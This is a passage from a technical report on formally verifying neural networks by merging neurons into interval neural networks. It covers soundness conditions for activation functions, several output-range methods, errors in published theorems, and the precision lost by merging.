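For the second condition, Sotoudeh and Thakur use the same network with the threshold function from the table, which outputs x if x is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. For the input 1, the hidden values are 1 and 0, and the outputs are (1, 1, 0).

The merged neuron's incoming weight lies between −1 and 1, so its value for the input 1 is 0 or 1. The edge to the first output has weight exactly 2, which makes that output 0 or 2. That output could be 1 only if the merged neuron had the value 0.5, which the threshold function never produces.

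More generally, suppose an activation function f lacks the weakened intermediate value property and the abstract domains are at least as precise as intervals. Then some network that uses only f and the identity function (which leaves its input unchanged) has a partition for which the merged network does not over-approximate the original.

The network has n hidden neurons whose incoming weights are numbers a₁ ≤ … ≤ aₙ for which no suitable b exists, and its output is the sum of the hidden values. For the input 1, it outputs f(a₁) + … + f(aₙ). The merged network can only output values n · f(b) with b between a₁ and aₙ, and by assumption none of these equals the sum.

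Sotoudeh and Thakur also suggest a repair that lets the merged network use any value from 0 to 1 as the threshold function's output at exactly x = 1. The merged neuron can then take the value 0.5, and the outgoing weights 2, 2 and 0 reproduce the outputs (1, 1, 0). Few analysts will need this repair, because almost all common activation functions are continuous.

### Shifting negative values upwards

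Negative outputs are a more practical problem, since Leaky ReLU and tanh can both produce them and are commonly used. Sotoudeh and Thakur solve this by adding a constant to every hidden value so that none is negative, then subtracting the constant's effect in the next layer.

Suppose that for all inputs in some region R, no hidden value is below a negative number C. The construction has two steps:

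1. Replace each hidden activation function f(x) with max(f(x) + |C|, 0). On R the maximum changes nothing, because f(x) + |C| is already at least zero. It only ensures that the new function is never negative for any input.
2. For each neuron in the next layer, add up its incoming weights from the shifted layer, multiply the sum by |C|, and subtract the result from the neuron's bias.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's notation has no separate biases, so they add at most one extra neuron per layer to supply a constant. In either form, the new network gives exactly the same outputs as the original on R. The merging is sound because the new network meets the first condition in the layers where the analyst merges neurons, and shifting a continuous function leaves it continuous.

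For the Leaky ReLU network with inputs between −1 and 1, the hidden values are never below −0.5, so C = −0.5. For the input −1, the original hidden values are −0.5 and 1, and the shift raises them to 0 and 1.5. The first output has two incoming weights of 1, so we subtract 1 from it and 0.5 from each of the others. The outputs are 0.5, −0.5 and 1, as in the original network.

We can also check that merging now covers the input 1, where it failed before. The shifted hidden values are 1.5 and 0, with an average of 0.75. An incoming weight of 0.25 gives the merged neuron this value, because 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. With the outgoing weights 2, 2 and 0, the three outputs are:

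- 2 · 0.75 − 1 = 0.5
- 2 · 0.75 − 0.5 = 1
- 0 · 0.75 − 0.5 = −0.5

All the weights lie within the merged network's intervals, and the outputs match the original's.

The shift requires a lower bound C on the hidden values. Tanh never goes below −1, so C = −1 works for every input. Leaky ReLU has no lower limit, so the analyst has to choose a bounded input region and compute C for it. The shifted network may give different outputs outside that region, so the merged network is only valid within it. By contrast, a merged ReLU network can be used for any set of inputs.

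Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that the bound C doesn't have to be tight. Merging is still sound with a loose bound, but the merged network is less precise because the weight intervals multiply larger values. In the example with the input 1, the second output ranges from −0.5 to 2.5 if C = −0.5. If C = −10, the merged neuron's value lies between 9.5 and 11. Multiplying it by a weight from [0, 2] and subtracting 10 gives the wider range [−10, 12], although the true output is still 1.

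The CORA merging rule described in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* also depends on the input region. It needs no shift because it stores an interval containing the merged neurons' values, and this interval can include negative numbers.

These results all concern functions that act on each neuron separately. Max pooling, a common operation in image networks that takes the largest of several values, doesn't fit easily into Sotoudeh and Thakur's framework, and they leave it to future work.

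### Testing a broader claim

Lal and Prabhakar claim that merging is sound for any continuous activation function, explicitly including tanh, if the network's neurons are annotated with group sizes. This claim conflicts with Sotoudeh and Thakur's theorem, because an annotated INN is equivalent to an ordinary INN after a single merge.

The three-output network shows the conflict when its hidden neurons use tanh and its output layer is linear. Lal and Prabhakar's definitions allow a linear output layer because the identity function is continuous. For the input 1, the hidden values are tanh(1) ≈ 0.76 and tanh(−1) ≈ −0.76, so the outputs are (0, 0.76, −0.76).

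Merging the hidden neurons under Lal and Prabhakar's rule gives one neuron with a count of 2. Its incoming weight interval is [−1, 1], and its outgoing intervals are [1, 1], [0, 1] and [0, 1]. If the merged neuron has the value h, the second and third outputs are each 2h times a number between 0 and 1. For the second output to be 0.76, h must be positive, so the third output cannot be −0.76. The merged network therefore does not over-approximate the original.

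Lal and Prabhakar's first theorem fails even more directly. It states that if every merged neuron takes the average of its group's values, weighted by their counts, each step of the original network has a matching step in the merged one. Here the average of 0.76 and −0.76 is zero, and a merged neuron at zero can only produce the outputs (0, 0, 0), whatever its outgoing weights. Their second theorem, that the merged network always over-approximates the original, fails because the original's outputs (0, 0.76, −0.76) are missing from the merged network's outputs.

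The theorems still fail when the output layer also uses tanh. The original outputs become roughly (0, 0.64, −0.64), and tanh preserves sign, so the same argument applies.

The paper states both theorems without including proofs, so it is hard to tell where the mistake arose. It also doesn't cite Sotoudeh and Thakur's work, which appeared three years earlier. There seems to be no published erratum or corrected version.

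The claim is still correct for continuous functions that are never negative, such as ReLU and the sigmoid. The same paper's method for computing output ranges relies on ReLU's non-negative values, so the mistake doesn't undermine its results for ReLU networks such as ACAS Xu.

For tanh, an analyst can apply the shift first. With C = −1, the hidden values for the input 1 become about 1.76 and 0.24, which average 1. The merged neuron takes this value when its incoming weight is zero, since tanh(0) + 1 = 1. The count of 2 doubles its contribution, so the outgoing weights 1, 0.88 and 0.12 produce 2, 1.76 and 0.24. Subtracting 2, 1 and 1 gives the correct outputs, (0, 0.76, −0.76).

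## How is the output range of an interval network computed?

Most verifiers cannot take an INN directly, because its weights can vary as well as its neurons' values. In an ordinary network, an edge with weight 3 contributes 3v, which is linear in the neuron's value v. Linear programming solvers and tools like Reluplex depend on this linearity. In an INN, the edge contributes w · v, which is not linear in w and v together.

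An analyst therefore needs a method that removes the unknown weights or bounds the products. The methods differ in speed and precision, and one is unsound.

### Box propagation

The simplest method stores a lower and an upper bound for each neuron and works out each layer's bounds from those of the layer before. Suppose the value of a neuron s lies between l(s) and u(s), and neither is negative, which is always the case after a ReLU. An edge from s to t with a positive lower weight contributes least when s is at its lower bound. If the lower weight is negative, the edge contributes least when s is at its upper bound. The bounds for t are therefore

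l(t) = max(0, Σ Wˡ(s, t) · p(s) + bˡ(t)), where p(s) is l(s) if Wˡ(s, t) ≥ 0 and u(s) if not,

u(t) = max(0, Σ Wᵘ(s, t) · r(s) + bᵘ(t)), where r(s) is u(s) if Wᵘ(s, t) ≥ 0 and l(s) if not.

For example, if s lies between 3 and 5 and the weight interval is [−2, 1], the edge contributes at least −2 · 5 = −10 and at most 1 · 5 = 5.

This rule can pick the wrong bound when an input neuron's value is negative. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) uses a rule that works for any signs. The smallest and largest products of a weight and an input always occur at endpoints of their intervals, so a program can compute the four endpoint products and keep the smallest and largest. For a weight in [−2, 1] and an input in [−1, 3], the four products are 2, −1, −6 and 3, so the edge contributes between −6 and 3.

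Wicker and colleagues study Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights. Part of their algorithm checks whether every network in a box of possible weights is safe for every input in a set. This is equivalent to checking whether an INN is safe. The full algorithm handled networks with millions of weights in a few minutes.

Box propagation is fast because it uses each weight interval only once per bound, but it does not track how the neurons' values depend on each other. Suppose the value of a neuron g lies between 1 and 2, and two other neurons, h₁ and h₂, both copy it. The output h₁ − h₂ + 5 is then always 5. Box propagation gives the range [4, 6] because it only records that h₁ and h₂ each lie between 1 and 2.

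Bounds that are linear functions of the inputs, instead of single numbers, preserve some of these connections. This is possible because a product of two bounded unknowns has linear bounds. For example, if w is at least 1 and v is at least 2, then (w − 1)(v − 2) is never negative, so w · v is at least 2w + v − 2. Wicker and colleagues use both kinds of bounds and find that the linear ones tend to be tighter but take longer to compute.

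*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) presents auto_LiRPA, a software library that automatically derives linear bounds for networks of almost any structure. The library can treat weights as uncertain in the same way as inputs, so it is an exception to Bondalakunta and Prabhakar's 2023 statement that existing verification engines cannot be applied to INNs.

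### The mixed-integer encoding

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal turn the output range problem into a mixed-integer linear program. They extend an encoding for ordinary ReLU networks, which *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had used to search for inputs that push the output above a given value. For each neuron t after the input layer, their version has a variable xₜ for its value and a variable qₜ that must be 0 or 1. Four constraints link these variables to the values in the previous layer:

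- Σ Wˡ(s, t) · xₛ + bˡ(t) ≤ xₜ
- 0 ≤ xₜ
- xₜ ≤ Σ Wᵘ(s, t) · xₛ + bᵘ(t) + M · qₜ
- xₜ ≤ M · (1 − qₜ)

M is a constant at least as large as the absolute value of any neuron's weighted sum before the ReLU. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal estimate it from the sizes of the weight matrices and biases and from a box around the inputs.

The constraints contain the fixed endpoints Wˡ and Wᵘ instead of the unknown weights. If the values xₛ are not negative, the weighted sum is smallest when every weight is at its lower endpoint and largest when every weight is at its upper endpoint, and it can take every value in between. The two endpoint sums therefore give the exact range of the weighted sum, and both are linear in xₛ.

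If qₜ = 0, the neuron is active. The term M · qₜ disappears, and xₜ can be any non-negative number between the lower and upper sums. If qₜ = 1, the neuron is inactive. The last constraint forces xₜ to be zero, and the first requires the lower sum to be zero or less, which ensures that some choice of weights switches the neuron off. The constraint with the upper sum then has no effect because M is large enough to cancel any negative sum.

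A solver finds the range of an output by maximising and then minimising that output's variable, subject to these constraints and the limits on the inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five outputs, so this takes ten optimisation problems. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal prove that the constraints describe exactly the INN's possible values. If the solver finishes and the inputs are not negative, the range is as tight as the INN allows, and any remaining imprecision comes from the merging.

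In Sotoudeh and Thakur's small INN from the start of the report, with x₂ = 1 and x₁ between 0 and 1, the constraints for active neurons include

h₁ ≤ x₁ + 2, h₂ ≤ −2x₁ + 2 and y ≤ h₁ + h₂.

Together they give y ≤ 4 − x₁, so the solver finds the true maximum of 4, whereas box propagation gives 5.

### Negative inputs

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal state their theorem for any input values, but it is false for some negative inputs. For example, suppose a neuron has a bias of 3 and one incoming edge, whose weight w can be anywhere in [1, 2]. If the input is −1, the neuron's value is 3 − w, which lies between 1 and 2. The encoding's lower sum is 1 · (−1) + 3 = 2, and its upper sum is 2 · (−1) + 3 = 1. The constraints then have no solution, because an active neuron would need a value of at least 2 and at most 1, and an inactive one would need a lower sum of zero or less.

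This can lead to a false proof of safety. An analyst who wants to show that the neuron never exceeds 1.5 can add the constraint xₜ ≥ 1.5 and check whether a solution exists. The solver correctly finds none, even though the neuron can reach 2.

The proof relies on a lower weight always giving a lower product, which is true only if the neuron's value is not negative. ReLUs ensure this in the hidden layers, so the proof can fail only at edges from the inputs, and only if their weights have different lower and upper bounds. Merging neurons in the first hidden layer usually creates such weights. ACAS Xu inputs can be negative, and Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal don't give the input ranges for their experiment on these networks, so readers can't check whether the condition held.

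The encoding is easy to repair by shifting the inputs before merging, as Sotoudeh and Thakur do with hidden values for Leaky ReLU and tanh. If an input is never below −1, for example, the analyst adds 1 to it and subtracts the weight of each of its edges from the bias of the neuron that the edge leads to. After merging, the new network meets the encoding's condition.

Suppose the weight interval [1, 2] came from merging two neurons with weights 1 and 2 and a bias of 3 each. The shift changes the biases to 2 and 1, so the merged neuron has the bias interval [1, 2]. The input −1 becomes 0, and the encoding now gives the correct range, [1, 2].

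The shift can also be done after merging, but the result may be less precise. Suppose two neurons each have two inputs with a minimum of −1. The weights are 1 and 2 in one neuron and 2 and 1 in the other. Shifting before merging lowers both biases by exactly 3. After merging, both weight intervals are [1, 2], so the reduction could be anywhere from 2 to 4.

Even a shift before merging can widen the output range. In the one-input example, the merged neuron without the shift outputs exactly 3 for the input 0, because the weight is multiplied by zero. With the shift, the input becomes 1 and the output range is [1, 2] + [1, 2] = [2, 4].

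A more precise repair is to divide the input set into regions where no input changes sign. If an input is never positive in a region, the analyst swaps the lower and upper weights on that input's edges. For the input −1, the lower sum is then 2 · (−1) + 3 = 1 and the upper sum is 1 · (−1) + 3 = 2, so the lower sum is correctly below the upper one. The drawback is that the number of regions can double with each input, reaching 32 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network.

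### Large constants

A large constant M also causes a practical problem. A typical solver starts with an easier version of the problem, in which each qₜ can take any value from 0 to 1, then splits it into cases until every qₜ is 0 or 1. The easier version is only useful if its bounds are reasonably tight, and a large M loosens them.

If a neuron's upper sum is 10, its value can't exceed 10. But adding the two constraints that contain M gives xₜ ≤ (10 + M)/2, so the fractional problem allows a value as high as 505 when M = 1,000, and no more than 10 when M = 10. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017), which uses a similar encoding for ordinary networks, describes running interval arithmetic first to find small values for M. Box propagation can find these values for an INN, with a separate M for each neuron.

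In a deep INN, though, even these constants may be huge. If each layer has 20 neurons, and each neuron can contribute up to 0.4 times its upper bound to every neuron in the next layer, the bounds grow eightfold per layer. After 20 layers they are more than 10¹⁸ times larger. Standard computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits, so a solver can't reliably handle numbers of this size alongside ordinary weights.

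### Interval star sets

Bondalakunta and Prabhakar avoid M by using set propagation. They build on Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2019), in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, who represent the possible values of a layer as a star set. A star set has a centre c, some basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ and linear constraints on the coefficients α₁, …, αₘ. It contains every point

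c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

whose coefficients satisfy the constraints. For example, the interval from 2 to 5 has the centre 2, the basis vector 1 and the constraint 0 ≤ α₁ ≤ 3.

Star sets suit ReLU networks because two operations on them are exact and need little computation. To apply a layer's weights and biases, a program multiplies the centre and each basis vector by the weight matrix, adds the biases to the centre, and keeps the same constraints. To keep only the part of a star set that satisfies a linear inequality, such as x ≤ 0, the program adds one linear constraint on the coefficients and leaves the centre and basis vectors unchanged.

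To apply a ReLU, the program splits the star set in two for each neuron whose value can be either positive or negative. It leaves the part where the value is at least zero unchanged, and sets the value to zero in the part where it is at most zero. It then uses linear programming to find and discard empty parts. Each split can double the number of stars, so a network with N neurons can produce up to 2ᴺ of them. Tran and colleagues find that the actual number is usually much smaller.

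In an interval star set, the entries of the centre c and the basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ are intervals, and the coefficients can't be negative. Bondalakunta and Prabhakar measure the inputs from the lowest corner of a box that contains them, which keeps the coefficients non-negative even when inputs are negative. For a layer with weight intervals W and bias intervals b, the new centre is Wc + b and the new basis vectors are Wv₁, …, Wvₘ, calculated with interval arithmetic. If every interval is a single number, this is the ordinary star set method.

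The layer step is sound for true intervals, but it is no longer exact. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's example, with α as the value of x₁, the hidden neurons become

h₁ = [0, 2] + α · [−1, 1] and h₂ = [1, 2] + α · [−3, −2].

The output edges both have the weight interval [0, 1]. Multiplying and adding gives

y = [0, 4] + α · [−4, 1],

which reaches 5 when α = 1. The true maximum is 4. The extra value appears because interval arithmetic chooses the weight from h₂ to y twice, once for the centre and once for the basis vector. It can use 1 for the centre, which contributes 2, and 0 for the basis vector, which removes the −2α that should bring the total down. A real run of the INN has to use the same weight for both.

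### Cutting an interval star

Bondalakunta and Prabhakar claim that cutting an interval star along a flat boundary is still exact. We can test this with a one-dimensional star that has centre [−1, 1] and no basis vectors, so it contains every number from −1 to 1. Cutting it at x ≤ 0 should leave [−1, 0].

Under their rule, the centre doesn't change, and the new constraint only requires the lower end of the centre to be at most zero. Since −1 ≤ 0, the constraint always holds, so the star is still [−1, 1] after the cut. The rule is sound because it never removes a point that belongs in the result, but the claim that it is exact is wrong.

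A point belongs in the result if a single choice of values from the intervals both produces that point and puts it on the right side of the boundary. The proof is mistaken because it allows a different choice for each condition. In the example, it includes the point 1 because the same star also contains −1.

This makes the ReLU step less precise. When the neuron is active, its range of [−1, 1] should shrink to [0, 1], but the star keeps the negative values, which a ReLU never outputs. If the next neuron multiplies the value by −1 and applies a ReLU, its true output is always zero, but the interval star gives a maximum of 1. Box propagation gets this case right because it sets negative bounds to zero after every ReLU. But on ordinary networks, stars are more precise than boxes because they track the inputs. Both methods are sound, so an analyst can run both and keep the tighter bound for each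 output.

Wide intervals can also increase the number of stars. In an ordinary star set, each cut restricts the coefficients, so many combinations of cuts are empty. In an interval star, a neuron's interval may include both positive and negative numbers for every allowed choice of coefficients. Neither cut then excludes any coefficients, so the number of stars doubles. Ten such neurons produce 1,024 stars, all with the same allowed coefficients. In the worst case, an N-neuron INN requires solving 2ᴺ linear programming problems, the same as an ordinary network, but an INN with wide intervals may come closer to that number.

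### How the two methods compare on time

Bondalakunta and Prabhakar timed both methods on a single processor core, using Gurobi for the linear and mixed-integer problems. One set of INNs had two inputs, two outputs, and random weights and biases between −1 and 1. They made the others from ACAS Xu networks by perturbing every weight and bias by 0.00001 to turn it into a narrow interval.

| Network | Hidden layers | Interval stars | MILP |
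|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15 layers of 15 neurons | 1.311 s | 0.291 s |
| Random | 20 layers of 20 neurons | 2.283 s | failed |
| Random | 20 layers of 50 neurons | 10.048 s | failed |
| ACAS Xu 2_9 | 6 layers of 50 neurons | 36.3 s | 320.9 s |
| ACAS Xu 3_7 | 6 layers of 50 neurons | 113.6 s | 583.8 s |
| ACAS Xu 5_7 | 6 layers of 50 neurons | 91.6 s | 595.2 s |

The MILP was more than four times faster on the smallest random network. On the two larger ones, Gurobi returned an "unbounded" status, which Bondalakunta and Prabhakar attribute to the large constants in the encoding. They don't mention trying tighter constants for individual neurons, so other versions of the MILP may not fail this way.

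On the ACAS Xu networks, the star method was five to nine times faster. It produced 36, 151 and 378 stars for the three networks, far below the worst case of 2³⁰⁰. The error in the MILP encoding didn't affect either set of tests, because their inputs were never negative.

However, Bondalakunta and Prabhakar report only the times and the number of stars, not the output ranges. The MILP computes the exact range of an INN, while interval stars may give a wider one, so the comparison doesn't show how much precision is lost for the extra speed. The loss is probably small for the perturbed ACAS Xu networks, whose intervals are very narrow. Merging usually produces much wider intervals, but none of the six test networks was merged.

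*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a different way to handle interval weights with stars. NNV3 is the latest version of a verification toolbox whose star methods go back to Tran and colleagues. Its ModelStar feature represents the uncertainty in a weight by adding a basis vector instead of widening the existing ones into intervals. This lets the tool track how the uncertain weights and inputs affect later values.

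If only one layer has interval weights and the input is a single point, ModelStar computes that layer's possible values exactly. If several layers have interval weights, it over-approximates. The added basis vectors also make the linear programs larger, and Tumlin and colleagues report that wide layers, or many layers with uncertain weights, slow the method substantially. A merged INN generally has interval weights in every layer. For example, merging each hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network into five neurons gives 175 weight intervals across seven layers of edges.

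### Replacing the INN with two ordinary networks

Lal and Prabhakar propose a reduction that would let an analyst use any ordinary verifier. They turn an annotated INN into two ordinary networks with the same structure. The lower network uses the lower end of every weight and bias interval, and the upper network uses the upper end. Both multiply each weight by the count on its source neuron.

Their theorem states that, for non-negative inputs, the INN can produce an output exactly when each of its values lies between those of the lower and upper networks. For other inputs, they divide the input set by sign and swap the lower and upper weights on the edges from negative inputs. They then compute the outputs of both networks with the star method of Tran and colleagues.

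The theorem fails when later weights are negative. Suppose the input 1 feeds two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, through edges with the weight interval [1, 2]. The output is h₁ − h₂ + 5, and all counts are 1. The hidden neurons can independently take any values between 1 and 2, so the output ranges from 1 − 2 + 5 = 4 to 2 − 1 + 5 = 6. But the lower network computes 1 − 1 + 5 = 5 and the upper network computes 2 − 2 + 5 = 5, so according to the theorem, 5 is the only possible output.

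The output falls as h₂ rises, so the lowest output occurs at the highest value of h₂, but the lower network always uses the lowest value. Box propagation avoids this error by using the previous layer's upper bound wherever the lower weight is negative, and it gives the correct range of [4, 6].

The error can also hide a violation in the network that the analyst wants to verify. Take an ordinary network with one input and six hidden neurons. Three of them have incoming weights of 1, 2 and 2, and each feeds the output with a weight of 1. The other three have incoming weights of 1, 1 and 2 and feed the output with a weight of −1. The output bias is 5. For the input 1, the output is

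(1 + 2 + 2) − (1 + 1 + 2) + 5 = 6.

Merging each group of three gives two neurons, each with a count of 3 and an incoming weight interval of [1, 2]. The lower network computes 3 · 1 − 3 · 1 + 5 = 5, and the upper network computes 3 · 2 − 3 · 2 + 5 = 5. An analyst would conclude that the output never exceeds 5.5 for this input, although the original network outputs 6. The error comes from the analysis, since the merged INN has a true range of [2, 8] and is sound.

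This mistake affects ReLU networks, unlike Lal and Prabhakar's earlier one about activation functions, which only affects functions such as tanh. Trained networks normally have weights of both signs, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the output ranges that Lal and Prabhakar report for their two benchmarks, one of which is ACAS Xu.

Another problem arises when a property compares several outputs. Lal and Prabhakar combine the results of the two networks by taking their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains both. Suppose the input 1 feeds two outputs directly, each with the weight interval [1, 2]. The INN can produce any pair of values between 1 and 2, including (1, 2). The lower network outputs (1, 1) and the upper network outputs (2, 2). Their convex hull is the line segment between these points, where the two outputs are always equal. A verifier could therefore wrongly conclude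 that the INN's two outputs never differ, even though this example has no negative weights.

The reduction does give the correct range for a single output if the inputs are nonnegative and no weight interval after the first layer of edges includes negative numbers. Increasing the inputs to a later neuron then never decreases its value, so the two networks give the lowest and highest outputs.

A single larger network can replace the two networks in the general case. The box propagation formulas consist only of weighted sums and ReLUs, so an ordinary ReLU network can compute them. It needs two neurons for each neuron in the INN, one for the lower bound and one for the upper bound. When the inputs are nonnegative, the weights have fixed values, and any ordinary verifier can search the input set for the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound on each output.

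This gives [4, 6] in the example with two hidden neurons. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's example, it gives a maximum of 4, compared with 5 for ordinary box propagation, because the verifier uses the bounds on h₁ and h₂ for the same input. The result isn't always exact. If h₁ and h₂ both copy an uncertain neuron g, the larger network still gives [4, 6] for an output that is always 5, whereas the MILP finds the exact value.

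## How much precision does merging lose?

Merging loses little precision when the neurons in each group have similar values and similar outgoing weights. Otherwise the loss multiplies from layer to layer, and after the six hidden layers of an ACAS Xu network the computed range can be millions of times too wide. Box propagation on the original network is an alternative that takes little computation and often gives tighter bounds than a merged INN.

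### Two small cases

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons,

h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, 0.8x).

The output neuron has no ReLU. Merging h₁ and h₂ gives a single neuron whose incoming weight interval is [0.8, 1] and whose value lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose first that the output is y = h₁ − h₂. This equals 0.2x, so the true range is [0, 0.2]. The outgoing weights are 1 and −1, and the merged edge gets the interval 2 · [−1, 1] = [−2, 2]. The INN's output range is therefore [−2, 2], twenty times as wide as the true range.

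Now suppose the output is y = h₁ + 0.9h₂, which equals 1.72x and has the true range [0, 1.72]. The merged edge gets the interval 2 · [0.9, 1] = [1.8, 2], so the INN's output range is [0, 2], which is only 16% too wide even though the hidden neurons are the same as before.

### Where the loss comes from

Let a group of n neurons have the values v₁, …, vₙ, and let their edges to some target have the weights w₁, …, wₙ. Write b for the largest of these weights and u for the highest value the merged neuron can take. If b is not negative, the merged neuron can contribute up to n · b · u to the target. The original neurons contribute Σ wᵢvᵢ, and the difference splits into two parts:

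n · b · u − Σ wᵢvᵢ = Σ (b − wᵢ) · vᵢ + b · Σ (u − vᵢ).

The first part comes from replacing every weight with the largest one, and the second from replacing every value with the highest one. For the two small cases at x = 1, they are:

| Output | Loss from weights | Loss from values | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ − h₂ | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| h₁ + 0.9h₂ | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.28 |

The values 1 and 0.8 cause the same small loss in both cases. Almost all the difference comes from the weights. In the original network, h₂ cancels most of h₁. The merged edge has one weight for both neurons, and that weight can be as high as 2, as if the network added h₂ instead of subtracting it. Merging neurons whose outgoing weights have different signs always loses this cancellation.

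Merging the target neurons adds another loss, because the intervals don't record which weights belonged to the same neuron. As a result, u can be higher than any value in the group. Suppose two inputs are both 1, and two neurons have the incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both neurons have the value 1. After merging, both incoming edges have the interval [0, 1], so both weights can be 1 and the merged neuron can reach 2.

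### How the loss grows with depth

Suppose a layer of N neurons is merged into groups of n, and every hull of weights is [−w, w] before scaling. If each merged neuron can reach the value u, one of them can contribute up to n · w · u to a neuron in the next layer. There are N/n merged neurons, so without biases the next layer's upper bound is

(N/n) · n · w · u = N · w · u.

The upper bound therefore grows by a factor of N · w per layer, whatever the group size. An ACAS Xu network has six such steps, one from each hidden layer of 50 neurons. With w = 1, the bound grows by a factor of 50⁶, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁰.

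A more precise analysis of the INN would not reduce this number. An INN can use the upper end of every weight interval in the same run, so it can produce an output this large, provided some input brings all the merged neurons in the first hidden layer to their upper bounds at once.

If the original network's weights are independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, so the typical size of its values grows by a factor of only about 2.9 per layer, or about 580 over six layers.

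### What refinement gains

Splitting every group in half also halves the scaling factors but doubles the number of merged neurons feeding the next layer, so these two effects cancel. Refinement improves the bound only because smaller groups have narrower hulls.

How much narrower depends on the weights. The following table gives the average growth of the box propagation bound for weights spread evenly between −1 and 1 and neurons grouped at random, with 50 neurons per layer, no biases and lower bounds of zero. The five steps are the ones between the six hidden layers.

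| Neurons per group | Weights in each hull | Growth per step | Growth over five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,500 | 50 | 3.1 × 10⁸ |
| 8 | 64 | 48 | 2.7 × 10⁸ |
| 4 | 16 | 44 | 1.7 × 10⁸ |
| 2 | 4 | 31 | 2.7 × 10⁷ |
| 1 (original network) | 1 | 12.5 | 3.1 × 10⁵ |

(The sizes that don't divide 50 evenly are approximations.)

Going from groups of eight to pairs tightens the bound about tenfold, and undoing the remaining merges tightens it by a further factor of almost 90. With random groups, most of the precision therefore returns only when little merging is left. A few unusually large weights make this worse, because a single one can set an endpoint of the weight interval shared by all the edges between two groups.

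### Proved error bounds

The theorems of Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, Sotoudeh and Thakur, and Lal and Prabhakar concern soundness, and none of them bounds how much merging widens the output range.

The closest result is Prabhakar's error bound for approximate merging with ordinary weights, where the biases and total incoming weights within a group may differ by up to δ. For a ReLU network with k layers after the input layer, the outputs of the two networks differ by at most

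b · ((2a)ᵏ − 1)/(2a − 1).

Here a is the size of the largest layer times the largest absolute weight, and b is δ times a factor of at least 1. (The published formula has (2/a)ᵏ, but the recurrence in the proof gives (2a)ᵏ.) The factor a appears because each neuron adds up the errors of all the neurons in the previous layer. The factor 2 appears because two neurons that are each within ε of the merged value can be 2ε apart.

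An ACAS Xu network has seven layers after the input layer. If its largest weight were 1, a would be 50 and the error bound would be about 10¹² · b. To guarantee an output error below 1, δ would have to be below about 10⁻¹², so the neurons in each group would need nearly identical totals. The actual error may be far smaller, since the bound doesn't account for errors canceling out.

### Choosing which neurons to merge

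There are about 4 × 10²⁹ ways to divide 50 neurons into five groups of ten, so an analyst can't try them all. Since merging is sound for every partition, the analyst can use any rule of thumb to choose one, including a rule based on test inputs.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tried only random partitions, 30 for each network size. The upper bound varied by up to a factor of two, even among partitions of the same size. They left better partitioning strategies to future work. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, one reviewer asked for a comparison of partitioning schemes and a measure of the over-approximation, and another asked how many more false alarms the method would cause.

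Lal and Prabhakar refined INNs by merging neurons in groups of four and then two, instead of eight. This shrank the ranges by orders of magnitude, but Lal and Prabhakar don't explain how they chose which neurons to merge.

Related methods suggest more deliberate strategies, which neither pair of researchers tested on INNs.

Neurons with similar incoming weights and biases tend to have similar values. For exact merging, Prabhakar gives an algorithm that starts with all the neurons of a layer in one group and splits groups until the neurons in each have the same bias, activation function and total incoming weights. It always finds the smallest network that exact merging can produce. If the totals may differ by up to δ, the smallest network is not always unique. For example, if three neurons have incoming weights 0.8, 1 and 1.2 and δ is 0.2, the middle neuron can join either of the others, but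 all three can't form one group.

This strategy suits Prabhakar's method better than it suits INNs. In her reduced networks, the merged edge gets the sum of the outgoing weights, so 1 and −1 correctly become 0. An INN gives that edge the scaled hull, [−2, 2], so an analyst has to compare the outgoing weights as well.

**Similar activations.** An analyst can also compare the neurons' values directly, either on test inputs or through their bounds on an input set. The merging rule in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* groups neurons with similar bounds. On an INN, this would reduce the loss from values but not the loss from weights. For example, the neurons h₁ and h₂ have similar values for every x, but merging them still makes the bound on h₁ − h₂ much looser.

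Merging can lose more precision when the neurons' outgoing weights have different signs. Suppose four neurons all have the value x, between 0 and 1, and feed an output with the weights 1, 0.9, −1 and −0.9. The true output is always 0. Merging all four gives the output range [−4, 4]. Merging the two neurons with positive weights and the two with negative weights separately gives the outgoing weight intervals [1.8, 2] and [−2, −1.8], and an exact analysis of this INN gives the output range [−0.2, 0.2].

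In a real network, most neurons have outgoing weights of both signs. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes a method that first splits such neurons into copies without changing the network's output, then merges only neurons that affect the output in the same way. For instance, one copy can keep the positive outgoing weights and the other the negative ones. Splitting would help an INN less than the small example suggests. The weights a copy doesn't keep become zero, so the hull for positive copies is typically [0, w]. With up to N positive copies, each with a possible weight of w, the upper bound can still grow by N · w per layer.

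An input that violates the property in the small network but not in the original is a false alarm, and it can show where the small network is too imprecise. Counterexample-guided refinement uses such inputs to choose which groups of merged neurons to split.

*Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (2023) studies this choice for a method that replaces neurons with linear combinations of other neurons. One heuristic compares each removed neuron's value with its replacement's value on the counterexample. Another also uses the network's gradient, which measures how strongly a change in each neuron would affect the result. An INN version could split the merged neuron whose value in the false alarm differs most from the values of its group in the original network. Lal and Prabhakar mention counterexample-guided refinement only as future work.

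### Is the INN better than box propagation?

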